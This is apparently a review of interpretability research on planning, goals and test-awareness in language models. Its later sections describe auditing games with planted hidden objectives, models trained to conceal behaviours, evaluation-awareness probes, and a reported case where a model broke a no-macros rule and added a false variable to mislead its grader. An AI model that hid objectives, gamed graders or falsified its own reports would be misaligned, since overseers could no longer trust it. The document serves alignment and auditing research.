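Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into text and back. The NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then steered Claude with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited text. This worked about half the time,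 producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some other lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6, although it reliably produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The newer model's plan may be spread over several tokens, or it may matter most at a different layer from the one the NLA describes.

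The "green" feature also responds to the word "green" in ordinary text. It is part of a plan only because it is active at the line break and shapes the words that follow. A probe for the concept of planning could miss it, so researchers looking for plans need to specify what a representation must do to count as one.

### Rival definitions

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model isn't necessarily planning when a probe can predict a later word from its earlier activations. They give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. From the activations at 6, a probe could predict that 10 will appear two steps later. But the model only has to add two each time, and it doesn't write 8 in order to reach 10.

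Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, therefore added a causal condition. By their definition, a model is planning for a later word if one of its features meets two criteria:

- *Future-token encoding*: the feature's direction promotes that word, placing it among the top candidates when read as a prediction.
- *Precursor influence*: subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one other token on the way to the planned word, and the planned word no longer appears.

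They applied this test to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Given the carrot line, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the model seems to have improvised.

The researchers also examined 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve, and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one planning case, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python code refers to as element 1. It wrote a comma after the name of the list, leaving room for an instruction that would contain the "1". When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The other 36 tasks received neither label. In some of them, the future word already appeared in the prompt. In others, steering produced nonsense, so the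 loss of the future word wasn't evidence for or against planning.

Hanna and Ameisen ask for more than a change in the intervening words. Their definition also has two conditions:

- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept more than one token later.
- *Backward planning*: it also causes the model to write a context that *licenses* this word, or prepares for it.

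Writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" involves no backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called. The model may still represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and this may be why it later writes "Austin". Backward planning differs from the earlier definition when an intervention changes the intervening words but not how well they prepare for the later word. Suppose that suppressing the "rabbit" feature changes "like a starving rabbit" to "like a hungry fox". The feature has precursor influence because suppressing it changes "starving" to "hungry", but "a hungry" prepares for "rabbit" about as well as "a starving" does.

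### Which models pass

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. One prompt, "Someone who handles financial records is", should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the noun it has yet to write. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made "an" less likely. Where models had wrongly written "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The same interventions hardly affected the cases that required "a". Models can get those cases right by default because "a" is the more common article.

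Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature simply happens to promote "an", which would require no planning. When they held all the other features fixed, so that only this direct effect remained, the interventions had much less effect. This suggests that the noun features work mainly through other features that choose the article. They also found similar features in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where it is much less plausible that the model is treating a phrase as a single long word, as it might with "an accountant".

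On couplets, the same models met only the first condition. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers steered it towards a different rhyme at the end of the first line, it used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word from two versions of the second line, the original and the one written under steering, and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each, so the words written under steering had not made that rhyme noticeably more likely than the original words did.

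Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a very different conclusion, that planning is universal in language models with at least one billion parameters. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on couplets and simple questions. In one couplet, the first line ends in "brick" and Gemma 2 9B completes it with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards words that rhyme with "pain", it is more likely to write "enduring sun and rain". To test whether a second line prepares for its rhyme, they removed the first line and the second line's last word, then had the model predict the missing word. All 23 models predicted words from the original rhyme family more often than chance.

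Both teams' definitions of planning require the words in between to make the planned word more likely, so they disagree more because of their tests than their definitions. A model can pass Maar and colleagues' test by preparing for the rhyme only in the last few words of the line. For example, "Bathed in golden" makes "light" likely however the line began. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced the rhyme to two attention heads that mostly influence words near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found occasional short-range plans in the larger Qwen models, such as a feature for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night". Small models may therefore plan a short phrase but not a whole line.

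### Where the plan sits

Steering at the last word of the first line has another weakness as evidence of planning. If a researcher changes the model's representation of "brick" so that it resembles "pain", the model has a different word to rhyme with. A model that looked back at the first line only when it needed a rhyme would respond the same way as one that had planned. The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own, so any rhyme stored there must have come from an earlier token.

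Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models. They paired first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They copied the activations at one position, across all layers, from the second prompt into the model's processing of the first. Then they counted how often the model's line rhymed with "fear" instead of "fright":

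| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
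| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B made much use of information at the line break. Around layer 30, copying the last word's activation became much less effective, and copying the line break's activation became more effective. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads. Changing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole activation at the best single layer. Each figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. However, Maar and colleagues had also found strong steering at the line break only in this model and Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

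In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word clearly better than a probe at the next token, yet copying the activation there had almost no effect. These models store information about the rhyme at the line break without relying on it, which probes alone would not have shown. Size doesn't explain why Gemma 3 27B differs, since the Llama model is more than twice as large.

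The copying experiment counts any word that rhymes with "fear" as a success, so it doesn't show that Gemma had chosen a particular word. Gemma may have passed on only the sound. The evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku is stronger in this respect, because Lindsey and colleagues found and manipulated features for individual words.

### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers have found much more detailed plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in way to simulate moves before making them.

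By the definition of Bush and colleagues, planning involves forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result. The game suggested which concepts such plans might use. For each square of the board, the researchers asked two questions:

- Will the player step onto this square again, and if so, from which direction next time?
- Will the player push a box off this square again, and if so, in which direction next time?

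Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers got the labels by letting the network finish the game and recording what happened. A linear probe that read only the 32 numbers the network stores for a square predicted the answers far better than a probe that read the board itself.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. Its plans became more accurate when the researchers made it wait for five moves before acting. There is weaker evidence that the network evaluates plans than that it forms them, since the evidence for evaluation is mainly examples of such routes.

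To alter a plan, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short route or a long one. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move to a square at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, depending on the layer they changed:

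| Route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

The probe's arrows also moved to the new route, so the network appears to have changed its plan and not just its next move. During training, these representations emerged together with the network's ability to solve more levels when given extra time.

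Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later worked out how a network of the same design builds its plans. The network stores information in *channels*, each holding one number per square of the board. The researchers could read the plan without probes because individual channels each stood for a direction of movement. Erasing what 59 such channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The network's weights extend a route one square at a time. At a wall, they produce negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last steps, so that another route can take over. The researchers used this explanation to improve the network, which had trained on 10 by 10 boards. After they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, it solved a 40 by 40 level.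 They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks.

Nobody has explained a language model's planning in comparable detail. Sokoban has a fixed board, four moves and simple rules, and this network's layout matches the board square by square. A language model can plan in terms of almost anything, and researchers don't know in advance where to look.

### Why planning has been easier to study

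Planning is easier to study than goals or values because researchers can compare a model's activations with what it does next. They can also replace a planned word, such as "rabbit", and check whether the model changes the line of verse to fit the new word. A plan to write "accountant" is also visible in the word before it, because the model writes "an" instead of "a".

This advantage disappears for plans that a model considers but doesn't carry out. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to read paths that a language model had not chosen in a simple artificial world. The first probe got 2.0% of paired cases right, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice got 19.5%. Sion then noticed that one can sometimes work out the unchosen path by eliminating the chosen one. After a redesign that ruled out this shortcut, accuracy was 52.1%, not reliably better than guessing.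 Sion does not conclude that the model ignores alternatives, because the probe may have been too weak to find them. Even a successful probe might only have reconstructed the path from the rules in the prompt.

The plans found in language models so far are modest ones for a rhyme, a grammatical article or a piece of code, mostly in models much smaller than today's best. A monitor for harmful plans would have to detect an aim that never appears as a single word. For such cases, Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing an attribution graph back from a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. But researchers would first have to use a probe or a difference of means to find a direction that represents the action.

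## What has been found when researchers look for goals?

Goals are harder to check than plans, because a goal can lead to many plans, and those plans can also serve other goals. A chess program may attack to win or because a user asked for an exciting game. Researchers have to decide what would count as finding a goal inside a model before they look for one.

### Goals as predictions of behaviour

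The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed crediting a system with a goal whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side:

1. Write down a candidate goal as a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
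2. Work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at each level of competence, assuming as little else about it as possible.
3. Choose the level that best predicts the real mouse's moves, and compare this prediction with random guessing:

goal-directedness = average log probability of the moves under the best prediction − average log probability under random guessing

If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, this gives (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5, or −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its moves just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a minus sign.

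If researchers have no candidate goal, they can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts behavior. But a high score means less when the class is larger. For example, a mouse that always turns left gets the maximum score for the goal of being on the left.

A low score may also reflect a lack of skill. If the mouse has a poor nose and can't tell where the cheese is 20% of the time, it may be trying as hard as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's result with the best result that its own abilities allow:

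goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, which it could measure only imprecisely. Suppose that two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. When the model only has to measure blocks, its measurements are accurate enough to build towers of 17 cm. If its actual towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75. Most models tested in early 2025 scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat.

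This measures how fully a model pursues a goal that researchers have given it, not whether it has goals of its own. Researchers also can't tell from behaviour which goal a model has when different goals lead to the same actions, such as helping users and getting high ratings from them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by probing a model's internal states. That may be too strong when researchers already know the goal, but safety researchers worry about models whose goals are unknown.

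### Goals as attitudes

Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that to know a system's goals, researchers have to find its attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "a war has broken out". A system can believe this, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal.

Finding which concepts are active in a model is not enough to identify its goals, because the same concepts can occur in opposite propositions. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A model can also take different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, it could believe that banks often refuse loans to members of some group without wanting them to.

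Chalmers uses the word "goal" broadly, to avoid a dispute over whether AI systems have minds. In this sense even a thermostat has a goal, because it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70.

He proposes that researchers work towards *thought logging*, a system that would record all of a model's important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might first list the goal of winning, then the judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. Ideally, the log would also show which attitudes led to which others. Chalmers expects this to take decades and finds that each current method provides only part of what is needed:

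| Method | What it contributes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, which finds the activations a model needs in order to recall a fact | Locates a whole proposition, such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" | Works for one fact at a time, depends on the wording, and covers only beliefs |
| Probes | Can read out some propositions, such as "the key is in the chest" | Need a separate probe for each proposition, and labels that researchers know to be correct |
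| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Produce a long list of features that nobody chose in advance | Mostly find concepts, with no clear way to combine them into propositions or to identify attitudes |
| Written reasoning | Comes in full sentences and may state goals | Often leaves out or misstates the real reasons |

Some researchers have partly solved the problem of combining concepts. They trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to find which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can read out, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. But they read out what the model represents as true rather than its goals. A probe for goals would need labels that state what the model's goals are.

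Most theories of what mental states are about rely on two kinds of evidence, which Chalmers calls *information* and *use*. A state carries information about cheese if it is active when there is cheese, and a probe can show this. Use concerns what the state leads the system to do. Roughly, a system wants something when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true, so evidence of use is essential for identifying goals. A goal may also be inactive for long periods, as a person's ambitions are during sleep. Chalmers expects such standing attitudes to be in a network's weights, where methods that read activations would not find them.

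Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which appeared a year later, are closer to a thought log because their descriptions can include an aim that nobody thought to ask about. But the descriptions also contain made-up details, so researchers would have to check every entry.

### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined a behavioural test with a search inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate mazes to reach a square marked as the goal. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole maze as text and wrote out its reasoning before it moved.

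The model made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, so the model seemed to respond to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In other mazes, where two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. On a purely behavioural definition, the model might count as having a second goal, since its tendency to move towards keys helps to predict its moves. But that tendency could also be a habit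 that doesn't involve wanting keys.

The researchers trained probes on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason, to find out what it represented. Given an activation and the coordinates of a square, a probe predicted whether the square contained the model's own position, the goal, a wall or open floor. A small neural network probe was right about 70% of the time. On 11 by 11 mazes it was right 75.7% of the time, compared with only 39.1% for a linear probe. By applying the probe to every square, the researchers could draw the map it decoded from the activations.

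The map was blurry because the probe, which nearly always marked the goal's true square as the goal, often marked neighbouring squares too. Its best single guess was on average less than two steps from the goal, even in the largest mazes. The probe was less reliable at identifying walls.

Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against this map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze. They conclude that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of these matches could be luck, since an inaccurate map will make some bad moves look good. The moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the map, so the model probably had more information about the maze than the probe could read.

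A second kind of probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves, all at once. The researchers compared activations from before and after the written reasoning:

| What the probe read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The map of the maze | 75% of squares correct | 60% of squares correct |
| The next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |

After reasoning, the activations contained less recoverable information about the maze and more about the next move. The probe also predicted the next two, three or four moves better after reasoning. For sequences of five moves or more, it did better before reasoning, but even then it got all of the first five right only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Reasoning seems to make the model represent less of the overall route and more of the next step.

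The evidence that the model uses these representations is weak. The researchers replaced its activations with those from a maze where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they did it at all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the maze or the token just before the move. Replacing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had found the map had no effect.

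The study found information about the goal's location and some information about the moves the model would make, but nothing that amounts to wanting to reach the goal. The prompt described the maze and told the model where to go, so the activations would probably contain the goal's position whatever the model was trying to do. A model told to avoid that square would need much the same map. Researchers could compare activations from both versions, but they might find only a representation of the instruction.

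### A goal that researchers planted

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested search methods against a known answer by planting an objective in a model and having other researchers look for it. They call this kind of test an *auditing game*.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku acquired the goal in two stages. The first stage used invented documents about a University of Oxford study that never took place. According to these documents, the study had found that all *reward models*, which score an AI's replies during training, share 52 biases. For example, they supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these biases in its replies to users and to hide that it was doing so.

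The resulting model put chocolate into all sorts of recipes, asked for tips and broke the usual conventions for writing code. All of this behaviour was explained by one objective, which was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. To succeed, auditors had to identify that objective as well as the habits it produced. Four teams of researchers tried without knowing the answer, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

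Researchers can't easily add to the four human attempts, because people who have learned the answer can't play again, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from 2025, describes an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts. Its main weakness was sticking to its first ideas. When another agent pooled the findings of many such attempts, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may be too favourable, because the researchers had used the same game to develop the agent.

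Interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed when these documents were left out of the SAE's training data. The SAE may have worked mainly as an indirect way to search for incriminating documents. In that case, the auditors learned from it what the model had been trained on and worked out the goal themselves.

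### Audits with natural language autoencoders

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an SAE and an NLA, neither trained on the invented documents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original experiment. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the objective in 12 to 15% of attempts. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools, according to Anthropic's announcement of the method.

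In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it and read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations during the reply. Some descriptions presented the behaviour as an example of known biases in reward models. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of a reward-model bias, which the auditors needed to cover all the habits.

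The NLA helped agents connect individual habits, but it did not help them find many more. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never reward models, so an auditor who picked that layer would have missed the objective. The NLA also began as a copy of the model it described, which had been trained on the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as an advantage, because training the NLA brings out what the model has learned. But it also makes it hard to tell how much of a description came from the activation and how much from what the NLA had already learned from the documents.

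A report counted as a win if it showed that the model knew its odd behaviour exploited documented flaws in reward models. This is evidence of a belief, by Chalmers's distinction. It is reasonable to infer from the model's behaviour and training that it also wanted high scores. An auditor who found the same belief in an ordinary model would need separate evidence that the belief was guiding the model's actions, because a model might represent the same facts merely because its training data described biased reward models.

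### More models and more behaviours

Testing a tool on one game with one objective gives little evidence of how well it works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours resemble goals, such as making users emotionally attached or serving Russia's geopolitical interests. Others are closer to habits, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on.

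Some of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. All of them then received further training not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and ended with ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right:

| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
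| The model's continuations of raw text, prompted by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The user messages that the model writes when asked to play the user, prompted by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Replies that the helper model begins and the audited model completes | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools seem to work by getting the model to reproduce its training data, and none of them looks inside the model. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write the user's side of a conversation, it generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent could tell what to test.

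SAEs helped little overall. Their best result was on models that are sceptical of AI regulation. In the easiest group of models, the agent discovered this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features for AI governance and criticism of government suggested what to ask. But with each of three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts. When an SAE showed features for programming competitions in a model that cheats on programming tests, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty made the results worse because the models admitted to faults they did not have.

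The agents' success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had stricter training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about 2 percentage points.

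### Would the same methods find a goal that nobody planted?

Planted objectives are probably unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow topics for experiments. They ran each model and its original version on the first few tokens of unrelated web texts, and averaged the differences between the two sets of activations. The average difference usually revealed the topic. One of the models had learned to love cats. When they added this difference to its activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write about coffee for cat lovers.

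An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying what a model had learned as agents that could only talk to the model, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Every training example concerned the same topic, and Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfit by learning to represent that topic all the time. Mixing unrelated texts into the training data removed most of the trace, though the models then sometimes learned the intended lesson less well.

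A goal that developed by accident would probably not leave such a trace, because it would arise from training on many different tasks. There might also be no document describing it. In the reward-model game, the model got a name for its behavior from the invented study, and the NLA could repeat that name. A model that learned to seek high scores without reading about the idea might have no single representation of it.

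Planted objectives may be harder to find in one respect, because researchers train these models not to confess, while an ordinary model with an unintended goal might reveal it when asked. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested an easier case, in which the team trained three models to sabotage Anthropic openly. A person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three and did not wrongly accuse either of two harmless models. This suggests that an audit would catch a model that made no effort to hide its aims.

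The most direct evidence on ordinary behaviour comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who tested NLAs, SAEs and activation oracles on behaviour that nobody had planted. They chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved predictions in this test. The researchers point out that most of the behaviour was simple, such as a coding mistake, and that a model may represent a more sophisticated aim more clearly. They also note that a sign of deception in an activation recorded after the model has acted may reflect what the model did rather than what it intended.

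In a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had instructions during training not to use macros, which are small programs inside a document or script. It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's descriptions mentioned someone grading the task and described the variable as a way to mislead that person. The model had written none of this down. Nobody had planted the behaviour, so it may reflect an unplanned goal.

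But a careful reader could have suspected deception from the false variable alone, so it is unclear how much the NLA added. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing such explanations by changing the model's prompt or activations. Researchers could do that here by removing every sign that anyone will grade the work. If the model still used a macro but no longer added the false statement, that would support the view that it was trying to fool a grader.

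## What has been found when researchers look for situational awareness?

A model can try to fool a grader only if it has noticed that someone may be grading it. Noticing this is part of situational awareness. Psychologists already used a similar term for how people perceive, understand and anticipate events around them, but researchers studying language models have mostly drawn up their own lists of what situational awareness covers.

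### How researchers assembled the category

The best-known list of tests for situational awareness is the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) reports that SAD has over 13,000 questions in seven task categories. The tasks test what a model says and does, without looking at its activations. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) groups the abilities they test into three: knowing facts about oneself, recognising one's circumstances, and acting on both. A typical test of this kind tells the reader to answer in one language if it is an AI and in another if it is not.

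Later lists differ, as *AI Awareness* (2025), *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) and *AwarenessBench* (2026) illustrate:

| Source | What situational awareness consists of |
|---|---|
| *The AI Risk Spectrum*, on SAD | Self-knowledge; recognising contexts such as testing; acting on this knowledge |
| *AI Awareness* | Telling training, testing and deployment apart; detecting risks in the environment; adapting decisions to the situation |
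| *The Reasoning Trap* | Five levels: recognising oneself as an AI, recognising the context, understanding one's training, reasoning about one's future, predicting one's own behaviour |
| *AwarenessBench* | Understanding causes of nearby events; recognising misuse; planning as conditions change; judging which stage one is in |

Some of these abilities, such as understanding causes and planning, would help a model with almost any task. This makes construct validity hard to show, because a test of situational awareness may measure general ability instead. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises this problem for SAD, whose scores correlate moderately with scores on a widely used test of general knowledge. It also warns that a model may recognise a public benchmark because it has memorised it, and calls the overall evidence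 on situational awareness "conflicted".

### The first probes

Interpretability researchers have concentrated on a model's ability to recognise whether it is being tested, which all four lists include. This ability matters for safety tests, and the prompts needed to study it are fairly easy to label. Researchers can take test prompts from benchmarks and ordinary prompts from logs of real conversations, but they would struggle to collect examples of a model reasoning about its own future.

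Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that earlier studies asked models questions such as "Does this look like a test?" Such a question suggests that the answer is yes, which is a reason to look for evaluation awareness inside the model instead.

Researchers built probes for Llama 3.3 70B from six sets of contrast pairs, using the difference of means at each of the model's 80 layers, and kept the best layer for each set. In one pair, the assistant is asked whether it knows it is being evaluated, and it answers "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. On 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) about whether a text comes from testing or deployment, the six probes had AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829. The probe chosen for further work scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for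 prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters.

This probe classified 100%, 94% and 81% of the prompts from three existing deception tests as tests. In a fourth, whose prompts are short and describe fairly realistic situations, it flagged only 37%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that many safety tests may already look artificial to models. But they noticed that the prompts it flagged tended to have more formatting, and that it reacted to real users' maths questions when these resembled a benchmark.

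Steering gave little support for the probes. Telling the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83% of the loss, but steering along the probes' directions recovered less than 5%. Features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered up to 25%. A feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, so a partial recovery does not show that a feature is related to tests.

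### Tests and their layout

To check whether such probes respond only to benchmark layout, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, collected four kinds of prompt: tests and ordinary requests, each in a benchmark layout and in free form. A language model produced the rarest kind by rewriting real users' requests as benchmark questions. Devbunova then trained two probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The standard probe learned only from benchmark questions and ordinary requests in their usual forms, while the paired probe learned from all four kinds. The table shows how often each classified a prompt as a test:

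| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines of dialogues from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise the layout. Rewriting real requests in an academic tone with the same layout barely changed its output, so it was not responding to formal language. Balancing the training data largely corrected this error, as it did for the nuisance attributes that Klein studied.

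The paired probe may still be detecting something other than tests. The prompts used to train and evaluate it came from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognise the sources. It flagged every prompt that was the first line of a dialogue, although such a line gives a reader little reason to suspect a test. It flagged none of the prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks that it had not seen in training. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the prompts are only stand-ins for the kind they represent, and takes no position on whether models have evaluation awareness.

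### How much the wording matters

A researcher who builds a probe from contrast pairs also has to decide how to tell the model that it is being tested. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much this choice matters. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, which combine into 36 pairs of framings. The task inside the framings was identical down to the last character. Each pair produced one direction per layer in each model, and Noël scored these directions on the same 400 SAD questions, using the formula common in this research:

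score = the largest value of | AUROC − 0.5 | at any layer

The main experiment used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. With one pair of framings, larger models scored higher, and the correlation between score and size (on a logarithmic scale) was +0.94. Noël then kept the wording that announced a test and changed only the wording for ordinary use. One alternative gave a correlation of −0.02 and another −0.82. A researcher could therefore have concluded that evaluation awareness grows with size, shrinks with size or is unrelated to it. Of the 36 pairs of framings, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

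Correlations based on four models can easily arise by chance, but each pair of framings produced much the same trend on separate halves of the questions, so the trend seems to depend on the wording. Earlier studies by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek had reported opposite trends with model size. Both results fall within the range Noël obtained by changing the framings.

Noël also calculated how much of the variation in scores is due to the model. An invented example with three models shows what this means:

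| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with framing A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Score with framing B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
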